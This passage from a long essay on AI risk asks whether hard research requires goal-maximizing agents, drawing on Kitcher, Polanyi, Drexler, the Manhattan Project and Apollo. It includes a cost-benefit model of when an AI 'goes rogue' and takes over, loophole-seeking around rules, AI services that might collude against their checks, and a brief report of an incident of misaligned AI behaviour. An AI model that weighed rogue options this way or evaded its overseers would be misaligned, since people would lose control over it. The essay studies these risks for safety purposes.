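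p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, F is 20, I is 5 and S is 1. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 5 − 10 − 5 = −10, so the AI keeps to its ordinary work. With a 99% chance, it is 9.9 − 0.2 − 5 = 4.7, so the AI goes rogue. Raising I to 12 would make the left side −2.3 at the same 99% chance, and the AI would not go rogue.

Scientists have almost always had a very low p, so a scientist whose I is 5 and one whose I is 12 would both stay in the laboratory, and we could not tell from their careers which was which. Carlsmith can accept this because he does not rely on motivation alone. He also wants developers to limit the AI's opportunities, which lowers p, and he is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, for which such limits could still work.

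He thinks this kind of safety tolerates error better than long-term goals do, and compares two tasks for an image program. The program can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Producing the most cat-like image possible demands a much closer match, because the search for that image will exploit any difference. Rejecting rogue options is more like recognising cats. An AI might act on a concept slightly different from honesty and still give the same answer as an honest person in every dangerous situation it meets. An AI that reshaped the future around a slightly wrong idea of value would not have this margin for error.

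Ngo suggested in 2021 that obedience could be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips, and that training might make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness, which people do not have. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have pointed them toward it. Carlsmith likewise contrasts our ancestors with current AI systems, which learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human writing early in their training. He accepts that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it.

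His main caveat is the loophole problem that Barnett and Gillen also raised, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". In the illustration above, giving every plan that involves lying an I of 12 does not help if another plan that would work equally well has an I of 3. The AI has to strongly dislike every route that might succeed, and a very capable AI might have a great many. Carlsmith notes that, under the classic argument for AI risk, even an AI with excellent human morals would find a morally acceptable way to take over.

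Making the rules absolute creates other difficulties. An AI with an infinitely strong rule against lying might become obsessed with tiny chances that something it said was false. He thinks the rules need a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the attraction of power but small enough to leave the AI useful. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange AI motives that nobody understands well, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that doing so could work.

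On this argument, human scientists are weaker evidence than the simple version of the hopeful view assumes. They show that an agent can search hard for a cure and still refuse some ways of getting it, but they give little evidence that the agent would keep refusing if it had thousands of other ways to succeed.

### AI research assistants in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* explains that the company means an AI that does clearly specified research while people direct it, including jobs that would keep an experienced researcher busy for several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs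 doing and several agents take on bounded pieces of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, from OpenAI's figures, that all categories of research activity have increased since the start of the year. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own systems, and the company has an interest in the result.

For people who share Ngo's view, this is close to what he described. The system does useful research over hours or days, people choose the direction, and it helps improve AI without first becoming able to take over the world. This also resembles Barak and Edelman's recommendation that AI systems be the engineers and people the executives. If such systems can also do much of the research on making AI safe, people may get the help that Ngo and Carlsmith hope for before facing the most dangerous systems.

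People who share Yudkowsky's view can reply that these tasks are not hard in Barnett and Gillen's sense. A person has defined each one and directs the work, so people may still be doing much of the search for new routes. The next target is a system that needs less of this help. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has described growing dangers from this acceleration and hopes the industry will slow down. According to Engadget, OpenAI had also acknowledged another incident of misaligned behaviour the day before its announcement.

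On balance, the announcement is modest evidence for Ngo's view on tasks that take a few days. Yudkowsky was most worried about systems well beyond that level, and his forecast allowed for a few years of roughly human-level AI first, so useful AI assistants in 2026 are compatible with both views. Impressive results in pure mathematics would also do little to show which view is right, because Yudkowsky had already accepted that a superhuman theorem prover might not be a dangerous agent.

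How the systems acquired their abilities is more informative. By Ngo's own standard, research skill that came mostly from learning to predict text would support him, while skill that appeared only after long practice at pursuing goals in complex environments would count against him. How long a system stays on course is also informative. If developers trained a system on three-day projects and it then ran a three-month project without help, that project would be about thirty times longer than those it trained on, and the forgetful scientist Ngo imagined would offer much less protection.

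## The view that institutions, more than individuals, make the discoveries

Yudkowsky, Ngo, and Barnett and Gillen mostly argue about what one mind needs to make a discovery. Grace replies that human power comes mostly from society, which suggests that a whole community may do the searching, with each member doing a little of it. If so, the optimization behind a discovery could be strong even though everyone involved got tired and had other interests.

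A community could exert more bits of selection than any of its members. Suppose one good drug lies among 1,048,576 compounds, and 1,024 chemists test 1,024 each. Each chemist picks the best compound in her own batch, which takes 10 bits of selection. Someone then picks the best of the 1,024 winners, which takes another 10. Together they have exerted 20 bits, though nobody has exerted more than 10. Each further bit doubles the work, so adding people soon stops helping much. Research also rarely divides this neatly, because each step can depend on the results of the last.

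### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how people can divide up a search whose steps depend on each other. He began with a test for whether people are cooperating, which is whether they would achieve less if isolated. Women shelling peas would shell just as many alone, but isolated scientists would work through the problems they already had and then run out of good new ones. Polanyi concluded that scientists must be cooperating even when nobody directs them.

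Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish quickly. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a full duplicate set, the team does little better than its best member. The helpers do much better when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because they can all see what each new piece makes possible. He thought that putting one person in charge of every move would reduce the team to that person's ability.

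Scientists respond to each other's published results as people solving a puzzle together respond to the pieces already in place. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment and thought markets were a special case of it, in which prices carry the information. Such coordination partly answers Barnett and Gillen's point about parallel work, because once a discovery is public, whoever is best placed can take the next step without anyone planning the whole.

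Nobody needs to be able to judge all of science, either. Each scientist can judge work in her own field and the fields next to it, and these areas overlap, forming chains of judgement that connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Scientists use these judgements to decide who gets jobs, grants and space in journals. They expect new work to be plausible, which discourages dissent, but they also encourage dissent by rewarding originality. When Lord Rayleigh reported in 1947 that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it surprisingly large amounts of energy, physicists could find no fault in the experiment but ignored it. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by doing so, though he accepted that the same habit sometimes suppresses good work.

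Polanyi also argued that nobody can steer science toward useful ends. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. Months later the atomic bomb released energy at the expense of mass, as Einstein's equation describes. This is good evidence that people cannot foresee the distant uses of a theory, but weaker evidence against directing work toward a goal already in sight, since other physicists were building that bomb under central direction at the time. Polanyi made an exception for emergencies, and his argument did not cover industrial and government laboratories, where much directed work happens. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating.

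### Kitcher's selfish chemists

Polanyi assumed that scientists who choose their own problems will spread themselves sensibly. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked when that would happen. He imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In his example, an experiment moves the odds from 51 to 49 in favour of phlogiston to 51 to 49 against. If every chemist is perfectly rational, they all change sides at once, and nobody is left to check whether the old theory could recover. Someone in charge of all of science would therefore want some chemists to change sides more slowly.

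Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thought science was better off for having them, even if each was unreasonable. This complicates Yudkowsky's view that people succeed only insofar as they approximate consistent goal-pursuers, because a stubborn geologist may be a worse reasoner and still improve the community's search.

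Kitcher then told a story about a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. All the chemists are rational and high-minded, so all of them choose X-rays. "They are still working on the problem," he wrote. In a neighbouring country the chemists are ruthless egoists who each want the prize for solving it. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. Joining a method is therefore like buying a lottery ticket, and a ticket is worth less when more people hold one. With n chemists on method 1 and m on method 2, a chemist on method 1 gains by switching if:

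p₂(m + 1) ÷ (m + 1) > p₁(n) ÷ n

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method succeeds with that many people working on it.

The following numbers are an illustration, and Kitcher used different curves. Suppose there are 100 chemists, at most one method can be right, and the chances of success are:

p₁(n) = 0.6n ÷ (n + 10)

p₂(m) = 0.3m ÷ (m + 10)

If all 100 chemists choose method 1, each has about a 0.55% chance of the prize. The first to switch to method 2 has a 2.7% chance, about five times as good, so a selfish chemist switches and others follow. They stop switching at a 70–30 split, where everyone has a 0.75% chance and anyone who switched would do slightly worse.

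| Chemists on methods 1 and 2 | Chance method 1 succeeds | Chance method 2 succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 (all choose the better method) | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| 70 and 30 (all seek the prize) | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 60 and 40 (about the best split) | 0.514 | 0.240 | 0.754 |

The egoists are no cleverer than the high-minded chemists and are not trying to help the community, yet they cut its chance of failure from about 45% to 25%, within half a percentage point of what the best possible split would achieve. A community of modest or selfish members can therefore search almost optimally. One of Kitcher's own curves gives a similar result, with the egoists dividing roughly in proportion to the promise of each method, which here would be 67 to 33.

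### When the community gets stuck

The result depends on a method paying off quickly when only a few people use it. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. To illustrate, suppose a method reaches its full chance of success, P, with 30 workers, and that with fewer its chance is:

p(n) = P × (3n² − 2n³ ÷ 30) ÷ 900

Let P again be 0.6 for method 1 and 0.3 for method 2. If all 100 chemists are on method 1, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to method 2 would have only about a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.6, although a 70 to 30 split would raise it to 0.9.

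Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole team at once, and in this example a team of eight is enough. Each member would then have about a 0.66% chance, and a ninth chemist would gain by joining them, so self-interest would lead others to follow. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that reaching a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

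Kitcher assumed that scientists know each method's odds of success, which he admitted was an idealization. Real scientists have only a rough sense that a method is crowded or neglected. He also thought that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment in an idea could push people toward a better division of labor, so the mechanism doesn't require scientists to be selfish. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, used a different model and found that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many fields, because the mavericks stimulate the followers to produce more.

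### Credit for being first

In science, the prize that Kitcher's egoists compete for is mostly priority, the credit for being first to publish a discovery. A scientist who finishes a week late may get almost nothing, however good her work. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explained this apparently harsh custom as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argued that the custom works especially well where a second success adds little, as with the structure of a molecule, which chemists need to find only once.

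The illustration above shows why the reward has to depend on results. If universities paid the 100 chemists for effort alone, nobody would gain by moving to the neglected method, and those who wanted to be right would stay with the better method.

In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens restated his claim that the rule brings about something close to the best distribution, then examined how it might fail. The philosophers Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that no central body awards the credit. Each scientist credits the person they first hear made the discovery, so the credit can go to the wrong person. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a proof by von Neumann that seemed to rule out certain alternatives to standard quantum mechanics, but few people noticed. John Bell found the same flaw independently in 1964 and received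 the credit.

Rubin and Schneider conclude that such patterns can disadvantage marginalized groups and push scientists away from the best division of labour. In the illustration, if people on method 2 expected only half the usual credit for a success, the split would settle at 86 to 14 and the community's chance would fall from 0.75 to 0.71, still much better than 0.55. These models leave out other harms of competition for credit, including the secrecy and sloppy practice that Scientific American mentions. They also treat all scientists as equally able, although a few produce far more than the rest.

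### Drexler's proposal to build AI this way

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed developing AI on a similar pattern. Research consists of many loosely connected tasks, none of which requires someone who can do everything. In AI research, for example, one group can improve training methods while others build benchmarks or design chips. Drexler argued that AI systems could take over such tasks one by one until together they could do almost anything, including building new AI systems. He called this comprehensive AI services, and contrasted it with the single mind with goals that researchers usually imagined. A network of such services could build a general-purpose agent but would not need one to run.

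Drexler's main example is language translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would be to translate a text and then stop. If its developers optimized it for both quality and efficiency, it would use all its computation for translating. Drexler concluded that strong optimization can narrow what a system does. Russell's warning about extreme side effects applies less here, because a translator controls little besides its text.

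Drexler also separated learning from competence. A brilliant scientist could still solve problems if a drug stopped her from forming long-term memories. Similarly, developers can release a fixed version of an AI system, test it thoroughly, and do the learning elsewhere by pooling data from many copies. Ngo's forgetful AI scientist was safe because nobody had trained its memory, whereas Drexler's services would be stable by design. The arrangement behind OpenAI's automated research intern is broadly similar.

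The difficulty is in connecting the services. When an unforeseen obstacle appears, someone has to decide which services to use next, and Barnett and Gillen would say that most of the dangerous ability lies in making that decision. Drexler expected people to guide the development of applications, with AI services proposing and criticising options, but he thought basic research could go quickly with little human guidance. Ngo and Yudkowsky had already disputed whether an AI that only proposes plans is much safer than one that carries them out. Someone who only wanted to make money with as little supervision as possible might also prefer a single agent to a collection of services.

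Drexler argued that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. A well-known voting puzzle shows how. Suppose three colleagues rank projects A, B and C. Ann prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Cara prefers C to A to B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no best option to maximize.

But Drexler also accepted that human organizations using AI services would naturally pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. A laboratory whose members have modest ambitions can still fight for a bigger budget every year, and his network of AI services could serve an ambitious company or government as readily as a hospital. He expected risks from misuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people thought.

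### What a community needs from its members

People who share Yudkowsky's view can reply that an institution produces workable plans only because some of its members pursue outcomes. A puzzle helper has to want the piece to fit and keep looking until it does. Polanyi himself wrote that "Discovery comes only to a mind immersed in its pursuit." Kitcher's egoists are maximizers on a small scale. The community reduces how much each person must search, but some members still have to search hard.

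Another reason Kitcher's egoists do no harm is that he gave them only two options. If a chemist could steal the credit from whoever solved the problem, her chance of winning the prize would rise from 0.75% to 75%. A maximizer would steal, unless it expected to be caught or cared about something besides the prize. The models show how well selfish people divide their efforts when they follow the rules, but don't explain why people follow them.

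Colleagues can catch a scientist's mistakes, but this depends on their being roughly as able as the person they are checking. Polanyi wrote that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them." A referee can reject a bad paper because she understands the neighbouring field. Polanyi did not discuss a scientist whose work was beyond everyone around her, but his description suggests that no neighbouring expert could tell whether she was right or honest. Even von Neumann had colleagues who could find a mistake in one of his proofs, although most physicists took decades to notice it.

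Drexler's answer would be to have strong AI systems check each other. He proposed services that criticise each other's work and compete to find flaws, and he argued that collusion between them would be easy to disrupt. If he is right, AI systems could still have equals to check them after passing human ability. People would then have to trust those checks, just as the general public, which cannot check a physics paper, has to trust physicists to check each other today.

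## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as concentrated effort toward one goal

Polanyi thought that central direction would cripple science, but he made an exception for emergencies. The US government treated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, as such an emergency. It later used similar methods for the Apollo programme, which first landed people on the Moon in 1969. Barnett and Gillen call the Manhattan Project "a central intuition pump" for the hard tasks they have in mind. If any human achievements came from a strong search toward a fixed goal, these two did, but it is less obvious who did the searching.

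### Half a million workers

In late 1942 the bomb was little more than a theory. By June 1944 the project had 125,310 employees. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it at some point before the war ended, or roughly one American in 250. At most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

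At Hanford, the Manhattan Project's plutonium site in Washington State, an average of 20% of the construction workers left every month. About three resigned for each one the managers dismissed, and those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, another job or poor working conditions. If every worker was equally likely to leave, a crew that lost 20% a month would have kept only 7% of its original members after a year (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Barnett and Gillen expect anything that solves a hard task to keep going when it meets obstacles. The organization at Hanford kept going even though its typical worker did not stay.

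Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to making uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium works at Hanford received 84% of it, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received 4%.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1% of federal spending. The government was also paying for the rest of the war, and it spent about three times as much on tanks as on the project, according to Brookings' figures.

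### One deadline and a claim on materials

American officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they put speed ahead of cost. By November 1942 they had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011).

The project also needed steel, copper and machine tools that other war industries wanted. In September 1942 Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken charge, asked Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, for the highest priority rating, AAA. A history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge describes how Groves wrote the letter for Nelson to sign and, when Nelson resisted, told him he would go to President Roosevelt. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, thought getting this rating was one of the project's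 turning points, according to a summary of the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview* from 1965.

The project did not get top priority for everything it needed, however. The Army's history, *General Priorities Program*, explains that officials kept its overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. They could still assign AAA, the highest rating, to particular orders when they could justify it, which gave Groves a strong claim on whatever was holding him up.

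### Starting before anyone knew what would work

In October 1942 Groves asked scientists at the University of Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb would need. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%. They told him their estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. Lenfle quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

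When Los Alamos opened in 1943, even the basic physics was incomplete. Nobody had measured how many neutrons are released when fast neutrons split an atom, and a bomb depends on that number. The laboratory's official history, *Technical Review to August 1944*, says that an efficient explosion might still have proved impossible, although this was extremely unlikely.

The managers pursued several routes at once. Groves's rule for choosing between a good method and a promising one was to "build both". Scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. In May 1942 Conant thought five methods looked equally promising, and warned that dropping some of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project soon narrowed the five to two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and built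 large plants for both. It also made plutonium, a different bomb material, as a backup for uranium.

Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe pursuing several routes at once as a way to hedge against failure and to get better information before choosing. Suppose five independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of working. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.83.

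| Number of routes | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last route added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, similarly found that the value of adding routes falls quickly after three or four.

The parallel routes added very little optimization, since picking the best of five takes at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. The physicists who had narrowed all the conceivable ways of releasing nuclear energy to a handful had already supplied far more. Groves's extra plants mainly improved reliability and saved time.

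Real routes also share obstacles. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that some fact of physics rules out every route, and that otherwise each has a 0.375 chance of working. Each route still has a 0.3 chance overall (0.8 × 0.375), but the chance that at least one of the five works falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁵) ≈ 0.72. Building more plants could not have removed the shared 0.2 risk, which only measurements like those Los Alamos still had to make could resolve.

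### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos had two main designs. In the gun design, ordinary explosives fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and the combined piece is large enough to start a chain reaction. In the implosion design, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it. The laboratory gave the gun priority because engineers understood guns. A small group worked on implosion as a backup, and another worked on a hydrogen bomb, which everyone knew would not be ready during the war.

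In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor arrived at Los Alamos. Its atoms split spontaneously about five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. The planned bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. The neutrons from the spontaneous splitting would start the reaction before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that the gun design would never work with plutonium. Lenfle describes this as a dead end, because the project had no workable bomb design for its plutonium, and none of the uranium plants had reached the purity that a uranium gun needed.

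Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it within two weeks. According to OSTI's *Implosion Necessity*, part of an official history, the physicist Robert Bacher led a new division to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led another on explosives. The implosion had to be almost perfectly symmetrical, which nobody had ever achieved. Oppenheimer told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to the abandoned gun work without losing more than a month, in case the measurements were wrong.

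The uranium problem had a different solution. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing a third separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded early on. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only to enrich the uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. Groves hired a company to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant in 90 days. Brookings puts the cost at $15.7 million, less than 1% of the project's total.

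Before this, managers had treated the methods as competitors. A simplified example shows why combining them helped so much. In natural uranium, about 0.72% of the atoms are uranium-235, a ratio of 0.00725 to 1. Reaching 80% requires a ratio of 4 to 1, about 550 times higher. Suppose three processes can multiply the ratio by 1.2, 20 and 25. On their own they would reach 0.9%, 13% and 15%, so all three would fail, which in the earlier calculation would have meant the project failed. Run one after another, they multiply the ratio by 1.2 × 20 × 25 = 600 and reach 81%.

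Lenfle concludes that the usual account of parallel routes, in which managers choose a winner from a list fixed at the start, leaves out much of what happened. In 1944 the managers combined some routes, added one they had rejected and moved people between others. Combining routes worked for the uranium plants because each produced the same substance at a different purity, but it would not have worked for two unrelated bomb designs.

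This is strong evidence for Barnett and Gillen's claim that hard tasks require finding new routes when obstacles appear. No plan written in 1942 could have specified the response. But the managers did not act as if they could calculate the best plan. Lenfle recalls a 1958 comparison by the economists Klein and Meckling between "Mr. Optimizer", who tries to choose the best design at the outset, and "Mr. Skeptic", who commits money in stages and expects to change his mind. Groves and Oppenheimer were closer to Mr. Skeptic.

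According to OSTI's *Final Design*, Manhattan Project engineers also accepted a uranium gun bomb that was less efficient than an implosion bomb. They froze its design in February 1945 and decided that it did not need a test. They tested the implosion design on 16 July, 12 days later than first planned. Three weeks later, American aircraft dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

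The project's physicists also considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the whole atmosphere. An explosion heats the air around it, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to repeat the process, the reaction would keep spreading. Several physicists found persuasive reasons why it would not. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a detailed calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. It probably resembles the reasoning they and their colleagues used before the first test, but nobody is sure it is the same.

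The fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists deliberately overestimated the gains. They assumed that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it and that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, although most such collisions would not cause fusion. The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away as light and X-rays.

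Even on these assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Sustaining the reaction would take a large ball of hot air, and the physicists considered one with a radius of 57 metres, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating each nucleus to 10 MeV takes roughly 15 MeV, so heating them all would take about 6 × 10³² MeV, not counting the electrons. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the ball would take more than a million kilograms, even if no energy were wasted. The first bomb released about as much energy as splitting one kilogram would.

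The margin was therefore small by one measure and very large by another. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

The people who did the calculation were checking for a side effect that their goal did not mention, the kind Russell warned about in AI systems. The calculation is weaker evidence that their values restrained them. A ruthless agent that wanted only to win the war would also have checked, since burning the atmosphere would have killed its own side. In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly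 weak". Most of the people who judged the risk in 1945 were building the bomb, and the public could not object to a risk it did not know about.

### How Apollo was run

Apollo was larger and less secret than the Manhattan Project. Stine puts its cost between fiscal years 1960 and 1973 at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times that project's cost. At its peak, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending. Its workforce reached about 400,000 in the mid-1960s, most employed by NASA's contractors. President Kennedy had asked in 1961 for a Moon landing before the end of the decade.

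NASA's most important design choice for Apollo was how to get to the Moon and back. One option was to land a whole spacecraft on the Moon and fly it straight home, which needed an enormous rocket. Another was to launch the parts separately and join them in Earth orbit. The third, lunar orbit rendezvous, left the return ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down. This saved a great deal of weight because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home stayed in orbit. But it required two spacecraft to meet in lunar orbit, where nobody could rescue the crew.

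John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, argued for the third option for a long time with little success. In 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote directly to one of the agency's top officials, and NASA adopted the plan in 1962. In both his case and Abelson's, the solution came from someone who was not in charge of the main effort, and the managers contributed by recognising a good idea and putting huge resources behind it.

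NASA compared all three systems on paper, where Groves might have built them all. It could do this because their physics was well understood and engineers disagreed mostly about weight, time and risk. Groves could not tell in advance which of his methods would work at all. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, draw a similar contrast between the Manhattan Project and Polaris, the American submarine missile programme, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. Even among equally ambitious projects, how widely each has to search depends on what its members already know.

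The deadline did lead NASA to accept risks. The cautious way to test the Saturn V, the three-stage Moon rocket, was to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages and add one working stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, decided to test all the stages together from the first launch, an approach called all-up testing. If, for illustration, each stage had an independent 0.8 chance of working the first time, the whole rocket would have had only about a 0.51 chance. But one success would replace at least three flights. The first launch, in November 1967, went well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly and two engines shut down early. NASA fixed the problems and put astronauts on the third, which took them around the Moon that December.

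In January 1967, before either launch, a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and its hatch opened inward, so they could not get out. NASA flew no crews for about 20 months. It redesigned the hatch to open outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin while it was on the pad.

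The pause shows that NASA was willing to spend scarce time on safety. However, the first programme goal in Stine's list was to land Americans on the Moon "and return them safely to Earth", so an agent that cared only about that goal would also have stopped to redesign the hatch. The pause is better evidence of a well-chosen goal than of people setting a goal aside for something else.

### How far the projects resembled maximizers

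Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can find a good deal of support here. The managers kept finding ways around obstacles. Groves built spare plants, much as an agent with a capped score keeps using resources to make success slightly more likely. The goal also outlasted the original reason for it, the fear of a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an investigation in 1944 dispelled that fear. Work continued toward a bomb for use against Japan, although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left and some other scientists later protested.

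Scientists had published the main facts about nuclear fission before the war, so physicists everywhere could read them. German scientists worked on fission too, but the Department of Energy's history describes their government's attempts at a coherent strategy as largely unsuccessful, and Germany was little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. Shared knowledge alone therefore cannot explain the American success. Concentrated effort mattered, although the United States was also much richer and its factories were safe from bombing.

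On the more hopeful reading, the projects could skip much of the search. The designers of the atomic bomb started from decades of openly published physics, so the project supplied only the last part of the optimization behind it. Their goal was also limited to building a few working weapons quickly. Both projects shrank once they had succeeded. The Manhattan Project's workforce fell sharply from September 1945, and a civilian commission replaced the project after Congress passed a law in 1946. NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings in 1970 as its budget fell, and the final landing took place in December 1972.

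This last point is the least conclusive. The American government went on building nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos continued its research on the hydrogen bomb, so the end of the wartime project was partly a change of management. The limits also came from outside. Many people at NASA would have liked to keep flying to the Moon, but stopped because Congress and the White House would not pay for it. This shows that the government could control a very capable organization, but it is weaker evidence of whether the organization's members wanted to be controlled.

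Control was weaker over the Manhattan Project than over Apollo. Stine reports that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. The half million people working on the project could have resigned, but only a handful of officials could have stopped it.

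Lenfle describes Groves and Oppenheimer as among the few people who could see the whole effort. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that does 97% of such a project, which would have the same overview while also doing most of the labour. Congress could end Apollo by cutting its funding because 400,000 people needed to be paid. An AI would not need wages, so its operators would have to be able to cut off its computers instead.

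## Whether major discoveries came from directed or curiosity-driven research

The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three years, but it started from earlier physics, mostly done with no thought of weapons. Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, ran the federal agency that mobilized American science for the war. Mills and Mills (2020) quote him as believing that the wartime advances were possible only because the country had "a large backlog of scientific data" from basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular use in view.

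If Bush was right, part of the search behind a hard achievement may be done by people who were not trying to achieve it. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure how large that part is. They have traced inventions back to their sources, compared scientists with different kinds of grants, and simulated searches on computers.

### Project Hindsight

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War, and it wanted to know what the money had bought. In a study called Project Hindsight, teams of military and civilian engineers examined 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Each team compared a system with its predecessor and listed what was new. It then asked the designers where each new idea had come from, and asked the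 people they named the same question, until it reached the originator. The teams recorded 710 "events", in each of which someone had conceived an idea and first shown that it could work.

*Project Hindsight* (1967), which presents the main results of the study Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson led, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done simply to extend knowledge. A recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of all the events.

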